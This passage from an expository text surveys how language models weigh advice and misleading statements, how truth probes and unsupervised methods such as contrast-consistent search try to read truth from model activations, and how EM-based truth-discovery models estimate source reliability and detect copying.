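- **A friend** has λ = 0.8 and receives no commission. Recommending a good product is worth 0.8 to her and recommending a bad one −0.8, so she recommends them with probability 0.92 and 0.08. Her recommendation raises the probability that the product is good from 0.5 to 0.92.
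- **A salesman** has λ = 0.2 and a commission worth 2. Recommending a good product is worth 1.8 to him and a bad one 1.4, so he recommends either almost every time. After his recommendation the probability is still about 0.50.

*Under the Influence* (2026) cites research suggesting that a Bayesian model of this kind is the best available description of how people weigh advice.

Wu and colleagues first tested whether models treat deliberate advice differently from information they come across by accident. Two players estimated how many more blue than yellow circles were in an image. The second player, who had the harder images, saw a number from the first player and could then revise their estimate. The number was either advice or the first player's actual answer, which the second player had secretly seen. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved their estimates less towards advice than towards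 a spied answer, as people do, and they moved less when the players were competing. But when the models reasoned step by step, they usually moved more than 60% of the way towards the other player's number, while people moved about a third of the way.

Next, the researchers wrote scenarios about finance, property and medicine in which a speaker recommended something to a listener. They varied how close the two were and how much the speaker was paid. Each model then rated the speaker's trustworthiness, the appeal of the payment and the quality of the recommended option. The researchers calculated how a rational listener would rate the option's quality given the model's first two ratings, and correlated the result with the model's own quality rating. A correlation of 1 means that the two quality ratings rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

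GPT-4o's judgements had a correlation of 0.91 with the rational listener's and 0.94 with people's. The smallest models did much worse, with Gemma 3-4B at 0.29 and 0.27. More surprisingly, some models trained to reason at length also did much worse. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the rational listener averaged 0.33. It was 0.79 when someone made a recommendation to the model directly, but −0.14 when the model was advising a user who had received one.

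Finally, Wu and colleagues removed the brand names from transcripts of 300 sponsored segments in YouTube videos and asked the model for the same three ratings. They also tried adding a one-sentence instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives.

| Model | Written scenarios (average) | YouTube sponsorships | YouTube with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
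| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

The ranges cover four ways of asking the question. The reminder raised the correlation in all twelve combinations of model and question, significantly in eight. This suggests that part of the problem is that models do not take the speaker's motives into account unless prompted. The researchers also suspected that long transcripts distract models. In ten of twelve comparisons, the correlation was higher for the shortest quarter of transcripts than for the longest, and in the other two, both correlations were effectively zero.

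The measure tests only whether a model's opinion of each product follows from its own ratings of trust and payment, so the drop does not mean that the models believed the adverts. A model that rated every product as poor would be suspicious of the adverts but would still score close to zero. Differences other than realism may also have contributed to the drop. Every YouTube segment was a paid promotion, so the motive varied much less than in the written scenarios, where some speakers received nothing. That alone tends to lower a correlation. In the scenarios, the model also judged all 16 speakers in one conversation, where the differences between them were easy to see, but it judged each YouTube segment separately. Wu and colleagues add that models may have responded to signs of the speaker's competence, which the rational model leaves out.

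All the models in this study are now at least a generation old. The finding that reasoning models did worse is based on o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, so it may well not hold for the reasoning models of 2026. The gap between short scenarios that state the motive and long texts that leave the reader to notice it is more likely to persist, since the reminder helped all three models.

### True statements that mislead

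A model that judges honesty by checking facts will miss a speaker who misleads without saying anything false. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) describes this pattern in a model from the French company Mistral. The researchers asked it to judge whether texts were deceptive and sorted the reasons it gave for its wrong answers. It often called a statement truthful because the content was logical or factually correct, regardless of what the writer intended. It also tended to accept personal opinions as sincere, since there was no fact to check them against. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but a system that treats honesty and accuracy as the same thing would be expected to make these errors.

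*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a true statement leads a model to a false answer. The test has 959 multiple-choice questions, each with an option for not enough information. A question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. The researchers then show the model either a true statement of the wage on 1 January 2016 or a false statement that gives the 2016 figure as the wage for 2015. Both statements point to the same wrong answer.

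Six open models (three sizes of Qwen3 and one each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2) were tested on questions that each had answered correctly without help. On average, a true statement about the wrong year, place or person led models to switch to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time, while a false statement did so 75.4% of the time.

The lower figure is arguably more worrying. A model that changes its answer after reading a false statement may have relied on a source over its own memory, which is sometimes sensible. But the statement about 2016 was no good reason to change an answer about 2015. Some of the changes may come from lucky guesses, since a model can pick the right option out of five by chance.

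Adding a correct statement about the right year almost eliminated the effect of the true but misleading one, which then switched only 0.9% of answers. False statements still misled models 21.0% of the time even with the correct statement present. Their effect depended on order, with 38.1% of answers switching when the false statement came first and 3.9% when the correct one did. The true statement about 2016 is compatible with the correct one, but a false statement contradicts it, so the model has to choose between them.

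Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether the misleading statement applied to the question. The models recognised the mismatch in only 62.4% of cases, even though each statement gave its date, place or subject explicitly. Even when they judged this correctly, they still chose the wrong answer in 20.3% of cases. Telling models to use only applicable statements roughly halved the errors caused by true but misleading ones, mainly because the models declined to answer far more often. The instruction also lowered their accuracy when the correct statement was present.

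These models are small by current standards (8 to 32 billion parameters), and they had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Wang and colleagues used two much stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to screen the questions for mistakes but did not test them, so error rates may be much lower for the most capable models. The test's misleading statements concern the wrong year, place or person, and the models never had to work out why a speaker would choose to mention the 2016 wage when asked about 2015.

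## Looking for truth in a model's internal states and probabilities

A model can give a wrong answer even when its internal state contains the right one. In the experiment with imaginary authors, Joshi and colleagues could read the true answer from a model's internal activity even when the model was imitating an author who got things wrong. If large models trained on ordinary text also have a representation of truth that stays the same whoever they imitate, a new kind of system may be unnecessary, because researchers could train a model on text as usual and then read the truth from its internal state.

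### How a truth probe works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token in the text. These numbers are called activations. A truth probe is a simple classifier used to predict from the activations whether a statement is true. Building one takes four steps.

1. Collect statements that people have labelled, such as "The city of Mâcon is located in France" (true) and "The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador" (false).
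2. Run the model on each statement and save the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, because by then the model has read the whole statement.
3. Fit a weight for each activation, plus a constant, so that p = σ(θ · h + b) is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Here h is the list of activations, θ the list of weights and b the constant. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
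4. Fix the weights and test the probe on new statements, preferably about other subjects.

The probe does not change the model. Each list of activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. θ is a direction in that space, and the probe measures how far along that direction a statement's activations lie. An even simpler probe uses the direction from the average activations for false statements to the average for true ones.

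Such probes do very well on simple facts. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one on Meta's Llama 3 8B, using statements about which language a person speaks, and it was over 95% accurate in all the middle and late layers. They also tested whether the direction affects what the model writes. After two false sentences, the model assigned the correct ending of the next sentence about 4.5 times less probability than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average activations for true and false statements tended to raise that probability.

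The fourth step is important because a probe can learn something other than truth. A standard check is to test the probe on negated statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) did this with probes trained on simple affirmative statements. It measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds.

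A formula from Bürger and colleagues, whose method *Social Priors* (2026) uses, suggests how a probe can be exactly backwards:

activations = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average for the subject. τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G separates true from false in general, while t_P separates them in opposite ways depending on whether the statement contains "not". Among affirmative statements, true and false therefore differ along t_G + t_P, and among negated ones along t_G − t_P. A probe that learned the first of these directions will rank negated statements according to

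(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, this is negative and the ranking is reversed. Training on both affirmative and negated statements and keeping only t_G fixes the problem. *Social Priors* did this for Qwen3-32B with statements about cities and Spanish translations, and the resulting probe scored 1.0 on both kinds of statement.

These are facts that anyone can look up. On a disputed question, a supervised probe has the same problem as human grading, because people supply the labels. If those people share a mistake, the probe that best fits their labels will reproduce it.

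### Searching for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using human labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It looks for a direction in the model's activations with this logical structure, which they reasoned few other things in a model are likely to share.

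It starts with yes-or-no questions and turns each into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model reads both, and the researchers save its activations. The most obvious difference between the two texts is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. They then fit a probe of the same form as before, which gives the "Yes" text a probability p⁺ of being true and the "No" text a probability p⁻. With no labels to fit, the probe's weights are chosen to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

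consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the confidence loss pushes the smaller of the two towards zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
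| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 in the first row. The last two rows show that the losses do not distinguish a probe from its mirror image, which labels every true statement false. Burns and colleagues tried both versions on the test questions and reported the better result. They also describe a way to choose between them without labels.

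They tested the method on ten sets of questions, covering topics such as whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. Averaged over five models, the probe was 71.2% accurate, while the models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after a correction for favouring one option. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Probes also transferred between tasks, and one trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other tasks.

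The result closest to the original aim came from a model called UnifiedQA. When Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 80%. The model's answers seem to have differed from what it represented internally, but the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, since the researchers note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect. Most of the models were not misled in this way. The researchers did not test the method on models that were actively lying.

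### Why consistency is not enough

A convinced Flat Earther is consistent too. He thinks "The Earth is flat" is true and "The Earth is not flat" is false, so a probe that matched his opinions would have a very low loss.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the problem arises for any property h that each question either has (h = 1) or lacks (h = 0), such as containing an even number of letters. If a probe sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, its consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Its confidence loss is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe for even numbers of letters therefore scores as well as a perfect probe for truth. They also prove that, for any probe the method finds and any way of sorting the questions into two groups, there is a probe with the same loss that sorts them that way.

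The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. In practice, a linear probe can only use what the activations contain, and training tends to settle on whatever is most prominent there. Farquhar and colleagues ran several experiments to test whether that is truth, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind.

They first added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of texts about whether a film review was positive. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, chance level, and many probes instead sorted the texts perfectly by the added word.

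Next, they introduced a character named Alice, described her as an expert whom everyone copies, and randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative." The probes then accurately predicted Alice's stated opinion but not whether the review was positive. With a post-trained model, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

In another experiment, the prompt never gave Alice's opinion on the question being tested. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the worked examples showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company. According to the prompt, she got those wrong on purpose because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies, while still doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in the random numbers used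 to start training. This case is the most relevant to human testimony, because Alice's errors follow from her motives and affect only one subject.

Farquhar and colleagues caution that their probes may not have detected Alice's beliefs. In the experiment where she states her opinion, the probe could have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice, which is also different from detecting truth.

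Burns had suggested elsewhere that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because predicting text from the internet is easier for a model that represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs could satisfy the same test. Adding more rules of logic to the test would eliminate "Banana" but not a character with coherent beliefs.

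The consistency loss may not even have contributed much to the results. Burns and colleagues got 70.1% from a method that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the two texts of a pair differ most. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods usually gave the same answers. These findings fit the explanation in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, the one between "Yes" and "No", and the method then picks up the next most prominent one, which need not be knowledge.

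Levinstein and Herrmann make a related case against both kinds of probe in *Still no lie detector for language models*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, they found that probes trained with labels on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. They also found, as Farquhar and colleagues report, that contrast-consistent search sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth, and they argue that consistency alone can never guarantee that a probe has found truth. Work on contrast-consistent search has continued, and *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) adds new measures of how robust its results are.

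### Statements the model knows nothing about

The probes described so far sort every statement as true or false, even if the model has never come across its subject. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) add a third category. They count a statement as true for a model if what the model learned in training supports it strongly enough, as false if that training supports the negation strongly enough, and as "neither" otherwise.

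The study used made-up names to create statements that no model could have learned about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". It combined these with true and false statements about real cities, medicines and word meanings, and tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

For a fair comparison, they let the older two-way probes abstain by adding a procedure that converts a probe's score into the set of labels it cannot rule out. The answer counted as "neither" unless that set contained only "true" or only "false". The probes still often labelled statements about invented places as true or false with high confidence. They also did worse on subjects they had not been trained on.

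Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own method trains three probes, one each to separate true, false and "neither" statements from the rest. It examines every token of a statement instead of only the last, since the model's internal states may reflect that a city is in the wrong country as soon as the model processes the country's name. This method was the most accurate on new subjects.

They then tested whether the directions affect what the models write. They cut off a statement before its final word, as in "The city of Riga is in", shifted the activations along a direction and measured whether the correct ending gained more probability than a random one. Their truth direction had an effect of 0.44 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.16 for the simple difference between averages. The direction from Bürger and colleagues' method scored 0.41 even though it transferred poorly to new subjects,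 so a direction can influence a model's answers without being a reliable guide to truth.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models do not represent truth and falsehood as opposites. Opposite directions would lie on a single line and have an "effective rank" of 1, while directions at right angles would have a rank of 2. The directions they found averaged 1.93. Their design may explain much of this, because each direction separates one category from the other two. If true statements, false statements and statements about invented things formed three equally distant clusters, the directions for true and false would be 120 degrees apart, which also gives an effective rank of 1.93 by the usual definition. The result still suggests that statements about invented things lie off to one side instead of halfway between true and false.

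It is less certain what the third category detects. An invented name is an unusual string of letters, so a probe could detect that it is unfamiliar without responding to anything about evidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that their invented statements need further checks as stand-ins for real ignorance. The datasets also don't include the different case of claims for which the training text contains a lot of evidence on both sides.

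### Where a truth direction could come from

Ravfogel and colleagues attribute truth directions to the tendency of true statements to appear together. Using an artificial language, they calculated how much a model gains by keeping track of whether a passage is true. Each example gives two subjects and an attribute for each, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are very many possible attributes, a model that works out which kind of example it is reading lowers its average loss on the second attribute by

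H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This is a full bit when half the examples are true and only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Even the smaller gain was enough for a truth direction to form in a small model trained on 99% true examples. The model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, but at that stage it predicted them just as confidently after a false statement as after a true one. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and the model's confidence after false statements fell at about the same time. No such direction formed when every example was true.

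Ravfogel and colleagues also explain how their model separates true statements from false ones. The model compares the attribute it has memorised for a subject with the one it reads. If they match, the contributions of the subject and the attribute mostly cancel, which leaves activations that are smaller overall. The next step rescales every set of activations to the same overall size, which produces this separation and makes the model more confident after a true statement.

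The evidence that real text has the necessary pattern is weaker. In a collection of 2,913 articles, events labelled "certain-false" appeared together in an article about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike did not happen would count as "certain-false", so the figure may show only that negative statements tend to appear together.

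More importantly for disputed claims, "true" in this artificial language means the attribute that appears most often with a subject, and the false attributes are random. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly describe the truth that earlier probes found as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data". If most of the text gave Churchill the wrong nationality, the same process would mark the wrong one as true. Krestnikov's experiments suggest the same, since his models preferred the truth to random errors but not to a false rule applied consistently.

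### Comparing a statement's probabilities

Researchers can also look for truth in a model's output probabilities, without examining its activations. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, compare how probable the same statement is after two different introductions, such as "The following statement is factually true:" and "The following statement is factually false:". The approach comes from Bayes' rule. If y is the statement, the probability that it is true is

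P(true | y) = σ( log [P(y | true) / P(y | false)] + log [P(true) / P(false)] )

The first term compares the statement's probability among true statements with its probability among false ones. The second is the prior, which is zero if true and false statements are equally common. Nobody knows the probabilities in the first term, so Srey and colleagues substitute those the language model gives the statement after each introduction. They average the result over five pairs of introductions.

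Subtracting one log-probability from the other removes some irrelevant influences. For example, it cancels most of the effect of rare words, which make a statement improbable after either introduction. In tests on 12 pairs of models with up to 14 billion parameters, the probability after "true" alone gave an AUROC of 0.63 and the probability after "false" alone 0.60, while the difference between them gave 0.69. The statements were short factual claims on six topics, translated into eight languages. The difference scored 0.78 in English but only 0.58 in Hindi and 0.60 in Thai. Asking the models directly whether each statement was true also gave an average of 0.69.

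Srey and colleagues also wanted the score to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the statements given a probability of 0.7 should be true. The average gap between the stated probability and the actual share was 0.115, the smallest of the ten methods they compared. But a small gap doesn't show that a method can tell true statements from false ones. Half of the statements in a balanced test are true, so a method that always answered 0.5 would have no gap. Their method had its smallest gap in Hindi and Thai, where it could hardly tell true from false.

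The scores may be this cautious partly because the method divides the log-probabilities by the number of tokens. Suppose a ten-token statement is e⁴ (about 55) times more probable after "true" than after "false". Bayes' rule gives a probability of σ(4) = 0.98, but dividing by ten first gives σ(0.4) = 0.60. The result also depends on the prior, the assumed proportion of true statements. When Srey and colleagues changed the mix of statements but kept assuming that half were true, the calibration gap grew to as much as 0.4. Using the real proportion reduced it to as little as 0.04, but no one would know that proportion for a set of disputed claims.

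Post-training made the method worse. Its AUROC was 0.74 for models that had only learned to predict text and 0.65 for post-trained models in their usual chat format. One would expect this drop if reward training distorts a model's estimates of what people write.

But those estimates are also limited, because the model learned what follows "The following statement is factually true" from people who wrote such things, some of whom were wrong. A Flat Earther may well introduce his claim as a fact. The introduction therefore selects statements that people present as true, which is still a kind of communication act. A myth that many writers have debunked should also be fairly probable after "factually false", so comparing the two probabilities may catch it, but this doesn't help with a mistake that nobody has noticed.

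### What a successful readout would show

Suppose a probe or probability score worked on new subjects and negated statements, was unaffected by Alice's opinion, and changed the model's answers when it was changed. Passing all of these tests would show that the model tracks something that agrees with truth on the statements tested. That something might not be truth itself, because several other things might agree with truth on the same statements.

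| Claim | Is it true? | What much of the text says | What careful writers say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | yes | yes | yes |
| Smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck | no | yes | no |
| Stress causes most stomach ulcers (in text from the 1970s) | no | yes | yes |

Most of the experiments above used claims like the one about Paris, where all three columns agree. A probe for common opinion would do as well on these claims as a probe for truth.

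Results are weaker on popular misconceptions such as the one about mirrors. When Farquhar and colleagues applied contrast-consistent search and similar methods to Chinchilla's activations on TruthfulQA, accuracy was poor. It improved when they began the prompt by describing a Professor Smith who answers carefully and avoids common myths, or by giving the same instructions without mentioning him. Such instructions should not affect a readout of the model's own view of the facts, but they probably would affect one that reflects the kind of writer the model is imitating.

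Even a probe that handled misconceptions perfectly might be tracking what careful writers believe rather than what is true. Researchers can distinguish the two only by using claims that careful writers also get wrong, like the one about ulcers. Such claims are hard to test because, while the mistake lasts, the people who label the data share it. Researchers could test old mistakes by training a model only on text from before the correction and checking whether a probe fitted to uncontroversial facts rejected the accepted view. The text would also have to contain some evidence against that view, such as case reports that it could not explain, so that the model could infer the truth. None of the experiments above does this, so they don't show whether a probe would track what the evidence supports or, like a human simulator, what a well-informed person of the time would have said.

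## Inferring facts from sources that make mistakes

Researchers can design a model that represents the truth of each claim as a latent variable, then calculate the probability that the claim is true from what the sources say. Truth probes, by contrast, are used to look for truth in models that weren't designed to represent it. Statisticians were using the first approach by the 1970s, with models small enough to work through by hand.

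### One claim and several sources

The traveller looking for a hotel asked only one stranger. With several sources, Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for source 1 × ratio for source 2 × …

Each source's ratio is the probability that it would say what it said if the claim is true, divided by the probability that it would say the same thing if the claim is false.

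Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.2, so its prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Three sources assert it, and each is right 70% of the time. Each source asserts the claim with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 7/3, or about 2.3.

| Evidence | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources assert the claim | 0.25 × (7/3)³ = 3.18 | 0.76 |
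| One source asserts it and the other two copy that source | 0.25 × 7/3 = 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Three independent sources assert it, but a 95%-accurate measurement contradicts them | 0.25 × (7/3)³ × 0.05/0.95 = 0.17 | 0.14 |

In the second row, each copy has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing, because the copiers would repeat the original whether or not it was true. In the third row, the measurement would contradict a true claim with probability 0.05 and a false one with probability 0.95, so a contradiction divides the odds by 19. The three sources together multiply the odds by only 12.7. A fourth independent source would raise the posterior to 0.28, slightly above the prior.

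A source that is right half the time also has a ratio of 1. A source that is right only 30% of the time has a ratio of 3/7, so its assertion counts against the claim as strongly as a denial from a source that is right 70% of the time. A system can therefore learn from a source that is usually wrong, provided it models the source as usually wrong.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the sources make their mistakes independently. This means that, once the truth of the claim is fixed, a mistake by one source does not make the same mistake by another more likely. Good sources will still agree often, because they are often right.

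### Learning reliability without an answer key

For most claims, a system has no answer key for measuring a figure like that 70%. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addressed this problem in medical records, where the people recording a patient's details make errors and the true answer may not be available. Its model estimates each observer's error rate even without the true answers.

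It can do so because truth and reliability each provide information about the other. If we knew which claims were true, we could work out who was reliable, and if we knew who was reliable, we could work out which claims were probably true. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

1. Give every source a starting reliability, such as 0.7.
2. Treat those reliabilities as correct and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each claim is true. This is the expectation step.
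3. Treat those probabilities as correct and set each source's reliability to the average probability that its answers are right. This is the maximisation step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose sources A, B and C each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, with yes and no equally likely beforehand. All three agree on 44 questions. A disagrees with the other two on 12, B on 14 and C on 30.

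In the first round, every source has a reliability of 0.7. When all three agree, their answer is right with probability 0.93. When they split two to one, the pair's answer is right with probability 0.7 and the other source's with probability 0.3. A's new reliability is therefore

(44 × 0.93 + 12 × 0.3 + 14 × 0.7 + 30 × 0.7) / 100 = 0.75

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
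| After 1 round | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| After 2 rounds | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| After 5 rounds | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Final values | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

C's estimated reliability falls because it disagrees with the others most often. Its answers count for less in the next round, which raises the estimates for the other two and lowers C's further. The final estimates match the values used to create the example, so the algorithm recovered them without access to any correct answers. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", and the table shows how slowly the estimates converge.

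The learned reliabilities also change some answers. A's final ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, while B and C together have a ratio of 4 × 1.5 = 6, so when A disagrees with both, A's answer is now more likely to be right, with probability 0.6. The model gets 90% of the questions right, compared with about 88% for a majority vote.

One number per source is enough here, but Dawid and Skene's model covers questions with several possible answers and gives each source a table of error rates. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation for a program that uses the method to combine crowd workers' answers, defines the entries as the probability of each response given each true answer. The table distinguishes a doctor who misses diseases from one who diagnoses them in healthy people. The shopkeeper who always says the hotel is past his window would get a ratio of 1,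 even if he is often right.

### The mirror-image solution

With three sources, the final reliabilities also follow directly from how often each pair agrees. Let a, b and c be the reliabilities, and let s_AB be twice the share of questions on which A and B agree, minus 1. If the sources make mistakes independently, then

s_AB = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The same holds for the other pairs, and combining the three equations gives

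(2a − 1)² = s_AB × s_AC / s_BC

In the example, A and B agree on 74 questions, A and C on 58, and B and C on 56. The values of s are therefore 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, and (2a − 1)² = 0.64, so 2a − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, A is right 90% of the time. If it is −0.8, A is right 10% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, and every answer the model had marked as correct is wrong.

The two solutions fit the data equally well. A source with reliability 0.9 says yes to a true claim with probability 0.9, and a source with reliability 0.1 says yes to a false claim with probability 0.9. So if we swap true and false for every claim and replace every reliability r with 1 − r, the probability of everything the sources said stays the same, however many sources and questions there are. Burns and colleagues' probes had the same kind of ambiguity, and a large neural network with a latent variable for truth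 can have it too.

The EM algorithm's starting guess determines which solution it finds. It finds the first solution if every source starts at an accuracy of 0.7, and the reversed one if every source starts at 0.3. Starting at 0.7 therefore assumes that the sources are mostly better than chance. That assumption is usually reasonable for people, but it does not come from the data.

Known answers can replace that assumption. If all three sources say yes to a claim that we know is true, the first solution gives those answers a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432, and the reversed one gives them 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.008. One known answer therefore favours the first solution by 54 to 1. However, it helps only with questions on which each source is about as reliable as it is on the known one, and people who know their capital cities may still be wrong about medicine.

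Having more than two possible answers also helps if mistaken sources tend to give different wrong answers, because frequent agreement then suggests that the shared answer is right. If they mostly give the same wrong answer, the question becomes much like a yes-or-no question again.

### Agreement that comes from shared errors

Suppose instead that A is right 90% of the time, while B and C are right 70% of the time but always give the same answers because they use the same handbook. B and C agree on every question, so s_BC = 1. A agrees with each of them on 66% of questions, so s_AB and s_AC are both 0.32. The formula gives

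(2a − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 1, so a = 0.66

(2b − 1)² = 0.32 × 1 / 0.32 = 1, so b = 1

The model now treats B and C as always right and the best source as right only two-thirds of the time. Adding more questions would not correct this, because these wrong reliability estimates fit the pattern of agreement perfectly.

When websites share an error, they have often copied it from another website. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, gives the examples of a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines. Counting the sites that carried such a story would measure how far it had spread rather than whether it was true.

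Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), use the mistakes that sources share to detect copying. Two good encyclopedias will give the same date for a battle because both are right, but they are unlikely to make the same misprint unless one copied the other. Let ε be the probability that an independent answer is wrong (0.2 in the figures below), n the number of possible wrong answers (100) and c the share of its answers that a copier copies (0.8).

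| What two sources do | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same true answer | (1 − ε)² = 0.64 | (1 − ε)c + (1 − ε)²(1 − c) = 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Give the same false answer | ε²/n = 0.0004 | εc + (ε²/n)(1 − c) = 0.16 | 400 |
| Give different answers | 0.36 | 0.36 × (1 − c) = 0.07 | 0.2 |

If the prior probability of copying is 0.2, one shared mistake raises the probability to 0.99, while three shared correct answers raise it only to 0.30.

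Recognising a shared mistake requires knowing the truth, so Dong and colleagues add an estimate of who copies whom to each round, alongside the estimates of how accurate each source is and which answers are true. Their algorithm then gives less weight to each source that may have copied. If three sources give the same answer and any two have a 0.4 probability of being linked by copying, they count as 1, 0.68 and 0.46 sources, or 2.14 in total. For the claim at the start of this section, the posterior would be 0.61, between the 0.76 for independent sources and the 0.37 for copies.

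The researchers illustrate the method with five sources that list where five computer scientists work. Only the first source is right about all of them. The fourth and fifth copied the third, with some changes, so a majority vote gets three of the five scientists wrong. Accounting for the copying leaves one error, and also estimating each source's accuracy removes it. The final accuracy estimates were 0.97, 0.61, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21, very close to the true shares of correct answers, which were 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

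They then tested it on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops, which often gave different authors for the same book. They took the correct authors of 100 randomly chosen books from the covers.

| Method | Books with the right list of authors |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weighting shops by accuracy | 79% |
| Allowing for copying | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, and counting similar lists as partial agreement | 89% |

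Ten shops each appeared to have been copied by more than ten others. A vote among those ten was right for only 58% of the books, so wide copying was not a sign of accuracy.

Weighting sources by their estimated accuracy can give worse results than a simple vote if the model ignores copying. This happened in a simulation in which 80% of the sources were copiers. Sources that repeated the same error seemed accurate because so many others agreed with them.

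A weakness of the detection method is that it assumes wrong answers are scattered. If 60% of the people who get a question wrong believe the same myth, two people who are both wrong will agree quite often without copying, and the ratio for a shared mistake falls from 400 to about 11. Dong and colleagues offer versions of the model that allow for common errors. But someone still has to estimate how common each error is, and if nearly everybody believes a myth, the model may label the myth as true and detect no shared mistake.

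### Scoring millions of websites

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Google, applied this kind of model to the web. Search engines had long ranked pages by signals that mostly measure popularity, such as the number of links to a page. The researchers wanted to score a site by the share of its factual claims that were correct.

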